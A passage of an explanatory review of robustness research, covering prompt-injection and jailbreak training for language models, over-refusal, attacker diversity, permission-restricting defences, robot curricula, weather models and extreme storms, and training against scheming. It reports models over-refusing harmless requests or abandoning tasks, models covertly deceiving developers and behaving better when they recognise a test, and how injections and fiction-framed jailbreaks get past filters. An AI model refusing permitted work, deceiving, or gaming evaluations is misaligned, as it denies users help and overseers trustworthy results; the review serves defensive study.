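| Direct injections | GPT-Red | New attacks | 0.05% succeeded |

For the test in the first row, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. This design suits a curriculum because it measures whether practice on easier levels carries over to harder ones. The practice largely carried over, but in the worst of these tests nearly half the attacks still worked. Some of the apparent failures are scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

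The coding result is the most relevant to unplanned events, since GPT-5.6 had not been trained on any injections in coding tasks. But the attacks probably still came from GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's patterns of attack. Only the recorded human attacks came from a clearly different source, and they were fixed texts that could not adapt to the new model. The perfect score includes one correction, made after a person found that the grader had wrongly counted an attack as successful.

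None of these tests trained a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the repeated challenge, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Tseng and colleagues, by contrast, kept breaking their defended Go programs by training new attackers against the finished versions.

The 4% is also an average over attempts. If 4% of the scenarios were always vulnerable and the rest never were, an attacker would gain nothing by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would break a scenario 87% of the time. The average alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

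GPT-5.6 differed from earlier models in other ways besides its training against GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues do not report a version trained without those attacks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement that training caused. The best evidence for a direct effect is the change in resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, an increase too large to explain by general progress alone.

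The improvement is less visible elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the version released in August, found jailbreak resistance only comparable to that of recent predecessors. The company calls these results directional and tested the model at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-Red had also trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, so the result is consistent with robustness improving mainly against the kinds of attack the attacker has practised. The same report gives GPT-5.6 a perfect score on known injections through connected apps, but an older model already had one. OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-6 Astra, describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6, after new training techniques and tests with newer attackers.

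### Safety at the price of usefulness

A model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, including harmless ones. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for this and found its normal abilities unaffected, but the announcement includes no figures. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft do report figures in a June 2026 study. They trained much smaller models with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task.

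Their attacker tries to get harmful answers from a defender. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 10 for how well it serves the attacker's request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

A = a × (c + d)/200

An answer with grades of 10, 7 and 5 gives the attacker a reward of 0.6. A refusal scores close to zero for a, which brings the attacker's whole reward close to zero. Half of the defender's training consists of harmful requests, on which it gets 1 − A. The other half consists of harmless requests, on which it gets a higher reward for relevant, detailed answers, so refusing everything would lose it half of the available reward.

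The attacker trained alone at first, because when both models started from scratch, the defender won too easily and had little to learn from. The two models then took turns, training for ten steps each. In a comparison over three runs, skipping the attacker's head start raised the defender's failure rate on one set of disguised harmful requests from 22% to 32%, although results varied widely between runs.

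The next table compares the defenders with those from two earlier methods, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures show how often harmful requests succeeded. The last two show how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lower is better in all five columns.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | DAN | XSTest, harmless | WildJailbreak, harmless |
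|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| GRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender on preferences between answers, produced the safest defender, but that defender refused almost a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests. The GRPO defenders refused far fewer of these requests but were easier to jailbreak. A larger attacker made the defender safer on every set of harmful requests but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Refusals of the harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, the highest rate reported for that set, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe compliance there as high. Scores on general knowledge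 tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the increase in refusals.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way agents can become overcautious. Standard training gives one score for a whole attempt, which doesn't show the agent where it went wrong, so it can learn to abandon the task whenever something in the data looks suspicious. That stops the attack, but it also lets anyone who can plant suspicious text prevent the customer from getting help.

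### When the attacks all become alike

The attacker in the GRPO study succeeded more often as training went on, but its attacks became less varied. By the end, it nearly always presented a harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Under GRPO, the attacker uses a framing more once it works, and then tries too few alternatives to find out whether they work as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety is why the defender remained weak on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in other styles.

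They tried two standard remedies, both of which keep the attacker's choice of words more random. Diversity here is the average distance between attacks on the same request, using a numerical representation of their meaning:

| Remedy | Attack success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Balancing each update to keep randomness steady | 83.8% | 0.30 |

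The bonus produced some new settings, such as a documentary or a training course, but every attack still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent. Random wording is a poor substitute for new strategies, just as extra walls don't necessarily make a maze more useful for training.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the collapse with a different defender and a simpler reward. The measure was the spread of the trained attacker's texts divided by that of the untrained attacker's:

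retention = Σ d(trained)/Σ d(untrained)

where d is the average distance between attacks on one request, and the sums run over all the test requests. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread, while attack success against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the attacks first became more varied, reaching as much as 166% of the original spread, so a short experiment would have given the opposite impression. Both studies come from Microsoft, and Tava did not test whether the narrower attacks led to a weaker defender.

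He and colleagues looked for that link. They used two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small agent and retrained it separately on each one's successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives some of the details:

| Source of training attacks | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
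| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The last column shows the success rate of the strongest of three attacks that were new to the agent. Training against the attacker that looked twice as good produced the weaker defence, and the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested. The success rates after retraining come from only 40 tasks, with attacks succeeding on 19 in one case and 11 in the other. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them.

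They partly blame repetition, because both collections stopped adding many new kinds of attack early in training. That would explain why thousands of extra attacks did not help, but not fully why the agent with more of them did worse. Training too hard on one trick might explain that. Whatever the cause, an attacker's success rate doesn't reliably show how useful its attacks are for training.

### Rewarding new strategies

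Attackers can also exploit a reward for variety. RL-Hammer's developers found that it satisfied their diversity check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE, built by He and colleagues, therefore tries to measure strategy instead of wording. It splits successful attacks into reusable components, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. A new attack earns a bonus if it works and the known components cannot account for it. When the agent trains on these attacks, it gets feedback on individual words of its output as well as a score for the whole attempt. This is meant to teach it to ignore the planted instruction while still completing the user's task.

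According to Zorz, standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small agents trained this way. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots, or four tasks. One agent also finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 65% compared with 62%, so it had not become safer by abandoning tasks. These results are better than those from either older attacker, but PIPETTE also changed how the defender learned, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new strategies alone.

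Another approach is to list the kinds of attack in advance. *AutoPI* (2026) describes Rainbow Teaming, which looks for a working attack for every combination of risk category and attack style. This guarantees some coverage, but only of categories somebody thought to list, as with a driving simulator that varies only a fixed set of properties. *AutoPI* also notes that Google's red-teaming for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google has not published how wide a range of attacks this produces.

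### The attacker who moves last

The defender's training eventually stops, however varied the training attacks are, and anyone who can use the finished system can then keep trying new attacks until one works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with full knowledge of the defences and a great deal of computing power brought the attack success rate back above 90% for many published defences.

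Ma and colleagues tried a much weaker attacker. It could see only whether an injection had worked, not the defence or the model's parameters. A language model guessed why the best attempts so far had succeeded or failed, then wrote a new one. It did this only six times for each target. One defence, PIGuard, scans incoming text for injections and removes anything suspicious. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it stopped all of a benchmark's standard attacks, but 28% of the adapted ones got through. A perfect score on a fixed list of attacks can therefore be a very poor measure of safety.

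The main reply to this objection is to assume some attacks will succeed and restrict what the agent can do. If the airline's customer only wants to know a hotel's cancellation policy, a separate program can limit the agent to reading. A hidden instruction to send card details then fails, however persuasive, because the agent has no permission to send anything. More permissive systems let the agent act but track where information came from. They might allow a payment only if the account number came from the customer, not a web page.

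Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they let outside material determine what the agent does, from "change my address to this one" to "do everything on the to-do list at this link". When GPT-4o-mini was used with the PIGuard filter, adapted attacks succeeded on 17% of the most precise requests and 54% of the vaguest. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three of the systems that restrict actions, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of request. An injection written to look like ordinary data can get past a filter, but the agent still can't take actions it has no permission for.

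Restrictions also make agents less useful. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70% to 46%. Progent and ROPE lowered completion rates by at most seven percentage points in the main tests. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, lowered them the most on four of the five models. The vaguest requests are the hardest to handle, because a customer who asks the agent to do everything on a list wants it to take actions that nobody specified beforehand.

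Adversarial training and restrictions can work together. An adversarially trained agent falls for fewer injections, so its owner may be able to reserve the strictest limits for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. *AutoDojo* tested restrictions on ordinary models, not on agents trained against a learning attacker, so it does not show how much usefulness this combination could recover.

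## Tests on events the training never contained

The value of a good test result depends on what was new in the test. The table lists four kinds of test, from weakest to strongest, for a car that has trained on children behind parked vans:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| New levels from the training generator | A van and a child in positions the car has not met |
| New families of level | A cyclist coming out from behind a skip |
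| A new adversary, trained after the car's own training has ended | A program that practises against the finished car until it finds a way to make it crash |
| Real use | Ordinary streets and whatever happens on them |

In *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, Ray (2026) trained simulated racing cars with a curriculum that gradually allowed sharper bends and more obstacles. The 500 test tracks came from the same ranges of bends and obstacles. This is the weakest kind of test, because no score on it can show how the cars would cope with ice or another driver. The best version of the curriculum scored 650 on average, with a standard deviation of 134. A simple schedule that widened the ranges steadily scored 617, with a standard deviation of 166, but its cars hit fewer obstacles (0.39 per track, compared with 0.60).

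Levels from new families are a better test, but the tester has to think of each family first. OpenAI ran a test like this on GPT-5.6 by trying prompt injections on coding tasks, which the model's training against injections had left out. An adversary trained against the finished system depends less on the tester's imagination because it searches for weaknesses by itself, though it is still limited to the moves its designers allow. KataGo failed this kind of test even after nine rounds of defensive training.

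Real use has no such limit, but controlled tests are still needed to show which part of the training produced a good record there, such as a driverless fleet's.

### What makes a comparison fair

In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. They dealt with three problems that can make a curriculum look better or worse than it is.

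The methods need different amounts of computing power. PAIRED's antagonist doubles the number of simulated steps, and PLR and ACCEL use some steps only to score levels. Gilewicz and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, counting the scoring steps but not the antagonist's. On the Go1 robot, ACCEL therefore trained on only 786 million of its billion steps. PAIRED and its variants took almost twice as long to run as the other methods, so their poor results are not due to too few steps.

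A curriculum usually gives the policy easier levels and also chooses those levels in response to the policy's results. A comparison with random levels from the full range cannot separate these two effects, so Gilewicz and colleagues added two controls that don't use the policy's results. One shrinks every random level to a tenth of its full difficulty throughout training, so that a 5-centimetre stair becomes a 5-millimetre one. The other draws a random difficulty for each level.

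The third problem concerns the tail average, or CVaR, which here is the success rate on the worst quarter of levels. Suppose a policy has exactly a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels and attempts each one four times. By luck, it will fail all four attempts on about 6% of the levels and succeed only once on another 25%. If the same attempts are used both to pick the worst quarter and to score it, the result is

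(6.25% × 0 + 18.75% × 0.25)/25% = 0.19

although the true success rate is 0.5 everywhere. The error is largest for policies that succeed about half the time and disappears for those that always succeed or always fail, so it can also change the order of the methods.

Cross-fitting removes nearly all of this error. The evaluator runs every level twice, picks the worst levels using the first set of attempts, and scores them using the second. The evaluator then swaps the roles of the two sets and averages the results. In a simulation of this example, cross-fitting gave 0.49. The reruns in *No Regrets* served the same purpose.

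### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Eight numbers described each piece of ground, including its slope, the height of its stairs, the width of its gaps and the size of its bumps. The policies had no camera or map of the ground, and an attempt succeeded if the robot walked a set distance, scaled to its size, without falling. The fourteen curricula were:

- three kinds of domain randomisation: the full range, easy levels only, and mixed difficulty;
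- the terrain rule that Rudin and colleagues used, which promotes robots that do well and demotes those that do badly;
- PLR, and a version of it that scores levels by learnability;
- four versions of ACCEL;
- four versions of PAIRED.

With five training runs for each combination of curriculum and robot, this made 350 runs. Gilewicz and colleagues tested the policies on random ground at a quarter, a half and all of the full difficulty. They also built a held-out set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks in regular patterns that no curriculum had used. The next table gives the best method for each robot at a quarter of full difficulty and on the held-out ground:

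| Robot | Best on random ground | Best on held-out ground |
|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL with growing edits, 91.2% | ACCEL with growing edits, 59.0% |
| Go1 | ACCEL scored by learning progress, 64.0% | Terrain rule, 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain rule, 34.1% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain rule, 60.1% | PLR scored by learnability, 45.2% |
| Spot | PAIRED with two-way copying, 17.9% | PAIRED with two-way copying, 23.2% |

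On three of the five robots, a team that tested only on random ground would not have picked the method that did best on held-out ground. PAIRED with two-way copying was the best method on Spot but succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts on Go2.

For each robot and each of the four sets of levels, the researchers formed a "top group" of the best method and all those not significantly worse. The terrain rule was in 13 of the 20 groups, ACCEL in 11, and domain randomisation over the full range in none. No method was in all of them. These counts are only a rough guide because an erratic method can get into a top group more easily than a steady one. On W01-TEK, a method that averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points was in the group for random ground, while training on easy levels, which averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7, was not. The researchers also didn't correct the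 significance tests for the large number of comparisons.

Go1 and Barkour show most clearly what the easy levels contributed:

| Training levels | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Randomisation, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Randomisation, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
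| Terrain rule | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PLR scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On random ground, the terrain rule beat full-range randomisation by 27.4 percentage points on Go1, and easy levels alone gave 26.7 of those points. There was little left to gain, because the robots also had to follow instructions to turn, and even a perfect walker would cover the required distance on only about 70% of Go1's levels.

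On held-out terrain, the terrain rule beat full-range randomisation by 15.6 points on Go1. Training on easy levels alone gave 8.4 of those points and mixing difficulties gave 12.3, which leaves about three points for adapting to the robot's results. On Barkour, adapting added nearly nine points. It therefore seems to help most on unfamiliar ground, though less than a comparison with only full-range randomisation would suggest.

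The random test at a quarter of full difficulty may favour methods that train on easy levels. But on Barkour, training on easy levels also worked better at full difficulty, succeeding in 2.4% of attempts, compared with 1.0% for the policy trained on that same kind of ground. Both rates are very low, and training at full difficulty probably did worse because a robot learns little from ground on which it nearly always falls. Except on Spot, the methods that did well on average at a quarter of full difficulty also did well on their worst quarter of levels, so their gains did not come at the expense of the hardest ground.

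The held-out terrain was only moderately new. Training included slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks in random mixtures, and the held-out set arranged similar features in regular patterns and made some of them larger. For example, its trenches were up to 20 centimetres wide (before scaling for the robot's size), while the gaps in training were at most 6. Gilewicz and colleagues did not train an adversary against the finished policies or test those policies on real robots. On Go1 and Barkour, the policies were still improving when training stopped, so longer runs could change the ranking.

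### Removing the strongest storms from a weather model's training

Training in the robot benchmark already included milder forms of the test conditions, so the benchmark cannot measure how well a learner copes when a whole class of severe events is missing from training. Weather records allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can delete one kind of event and keep nearly everything else. The weather model in this experiment only makes predictions and was trained without a curriculum, but the experiment tests the assumption behind many curricula that practice on mild events prepares a system for severe ones.

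Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a model called FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015. It learns to predict the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead, and longer forecasts repeat this step. The researchers made five versions of the training data:

- the full record;
- a record without strong tropical cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale, which removed a quarter of the data;
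- a record of the same reduced size that kept every strong cyclone and lost other weather at random;
- a record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- a record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In this dataset, Category 5 meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals, and the record without strong cyclones contained no tropical pressure below 988.

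For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the pressure forecasts from models trained on strong storms fell below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, and their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Over the 20 storms, these models did worst when the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data. They predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in that data, so people in the path of a devastating storm would have received a forecast of a moderate one.

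Models trained on the equally small record with strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full record, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause. Ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Training on winter storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressures, did not help these models, probably because those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. The models did better when they had trained on strong cyclones from another ocean. Those whose training data lacked only the western Pacific cyclones or only the North Atlantic ones predicted that unseen storms there would intensify, and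 many of their forecasts went well below 970. On three of the 13 western Pacific storms tested, they did about as well as models trained on everything. So the models could apply some of what they learned from severe storms to storms elsewhere that work the same way, but could not extend what they learned from weak storms to severe ones.

A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in rainfall. In April 2024, Dubai and its surroundings received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the region's maximum of 33 in the training data. Two newer models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers then trained GraphCast further on data altered to cap the rain in those storms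 at 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

The altered data hid the severe storms from the model but also trained it to predict at most 30 millimetres for such storms. The experiment shows that rain elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but less clearly than if the storms had been deleted. The study also found that including severe events in the training data is sometimes not enough. For five storms with more than 90 millimetres of rain, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126. The researchers attributed this partly to such models' tendency to smooth out small, intense features.

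AI models can forecast strong cyclones well when their training data includes such storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent models on 178 cyclones. The operational AI models improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database and has made live forecasts since June 2025. It predicts a storm's path as accurately as the best global models do more than a day later, and predicts strength better than specialised models do. The live forecasts test the model in real use, but not on storms stronger than any in its training data.

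Simulated storms could fill that gap. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their simulation, it turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012 but became more than 20 hectopascals deeper. They list training data as one possible use for such storms. An obvious experiment would be to add them to the training record without strong cyclones and see whether the Category 5 forecasts recover. Sun and colleagues prefer to use storms from physics-based models for this purpose, because generative AI models have not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond those in their training data.

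### Rare levels that separate two goals

A policy can also be capable in an unfamiliar situation but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. The mouse can learn which goal is right only from the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

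The arithmetic is the same as for the careless driver who ignored hidden children. Suppose the return is always between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the policy's average return is within 0.001 of the best possible, it may well produce this mouse, which will fail whenever the cheese is somewhere else.

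An adversary that maximises regret would keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learned to go to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then

J(π) ≥ J_best − ε

on every mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen. J is the average return on that mixture. This guarantee assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. When it cannot, as with the trolley hidden behind the van, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid. The adversary must also be able to produce the revealing levels, and the reward must be correct on them. The last condition may be hard to meet, because designers who forgot about a rare situation may also have written a reward that is wrong for it.

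The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds, varying the share of revealing levels in the underlying training distribution from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They tested the policies on revealing levels only. With domain randomisation, the policies pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the corner-cheese world, PLR and ACCEL both learned the right goal at 1%, and some versions did so at even lower shares. ACCEL with an exact measure of regret learned the right goal in all three worlds even at one in 100,000.

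A program computed the exact regret by solving each level, which is rarely possible outside such small worlds. When ACCEL instead used a practical estimate, the best return so far minus the policy's current average, it did worse than domain randomisation in the most complex world. In that world the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, and the revealing levels had many keys but few chests. The policy rarely got a high return on those levels by chance, so the estimate was often well below its true regret. *No Regrets* found similar faults in other estimates.

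Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, which might do badly here. A mouse that always ran to the corner would never reach cheese placed elsewhere, so those mazes would get a learnability score of zero.

Most of these tests are weak by the ranking above, because the revealing test levels came from the same generator as the rare ones in training. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. One variation went further by allowing such edits. ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralisation even if the original generator never produced a revealing level, though only because its designers had given it an edit that could create one.

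### Training against scheming

A language model may behave well on a test without having the aims its developers intended. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes its work with the evaluation group Apollo Research to train against scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. As a measurable proxy for scheming, the two organizations counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

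Researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. One principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another requires the model to report violations. The researchers hoped that a model that had learned the reasons for the principles would apply them in situations unlike its training, instead of simply learning to avoid getting caught.

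Different researchers had built the 26 evaluations independently, with different methods and for different uses. Together, the evaluations contained more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although some rare and serious failures remained. These results are much better evidence of generalisation than results on more scenarios from the same designers would have been.

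The improvement was smaller on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT. Deception there fell by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, while covert actions in the artificial scenarios fell by more than 95%. OpenAI cautions that the figures for the realistic conversations come from a different method and are not directly comparable with the others. These conversations also involved simpler deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code.

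OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for another kind of alignment training. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AI systems, but the effects did not carry over to different, more realistic tests. Even on tests that resembled the documents, the effects of stories about misbehaving AI tended to disappear after the model was later trained in reasoning.

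### When the model recognises the test

The improvement may have been smaller in realistic conversations because the models could tell when they were being tested. They recognised tests more often after the anti-scheming training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement from 13% to 0.4% may therefore exist only in tests, and the published results do not show how much.

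More testing of the same kind would not settle the matter. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity that is missing as

ED = P_test − P_use

where P is the rate of some behaviour, measured on the same tasks in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like ordinary use. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer wants to claim that the rate in use is below 10%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false. They also prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal the difference. A model that behaves well in every test and never in use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

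Asking models whether they have noticed a test is not enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognized a test. These signs appeared in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

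A model can more easily recognize a test when the event being tested is rare. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 is a test, every test offers the model a chance to deceive its developer unnoticed, and only one real interaction in 100,000 offers the same chance. About 99% of these chances would then be tests, however realistic the scenarios were, so a model could guess that it was being tested and nearly always be right without noticing any flaw in the scenario.

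Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend presenting the same task in both kinds of setting and reporting the results separately. This works for tasks that are common in real use, like fixing a user's code. It is much harder for an emergency that has so far appeared only in tests, because nobody knows what an ordinary version of it would look like.
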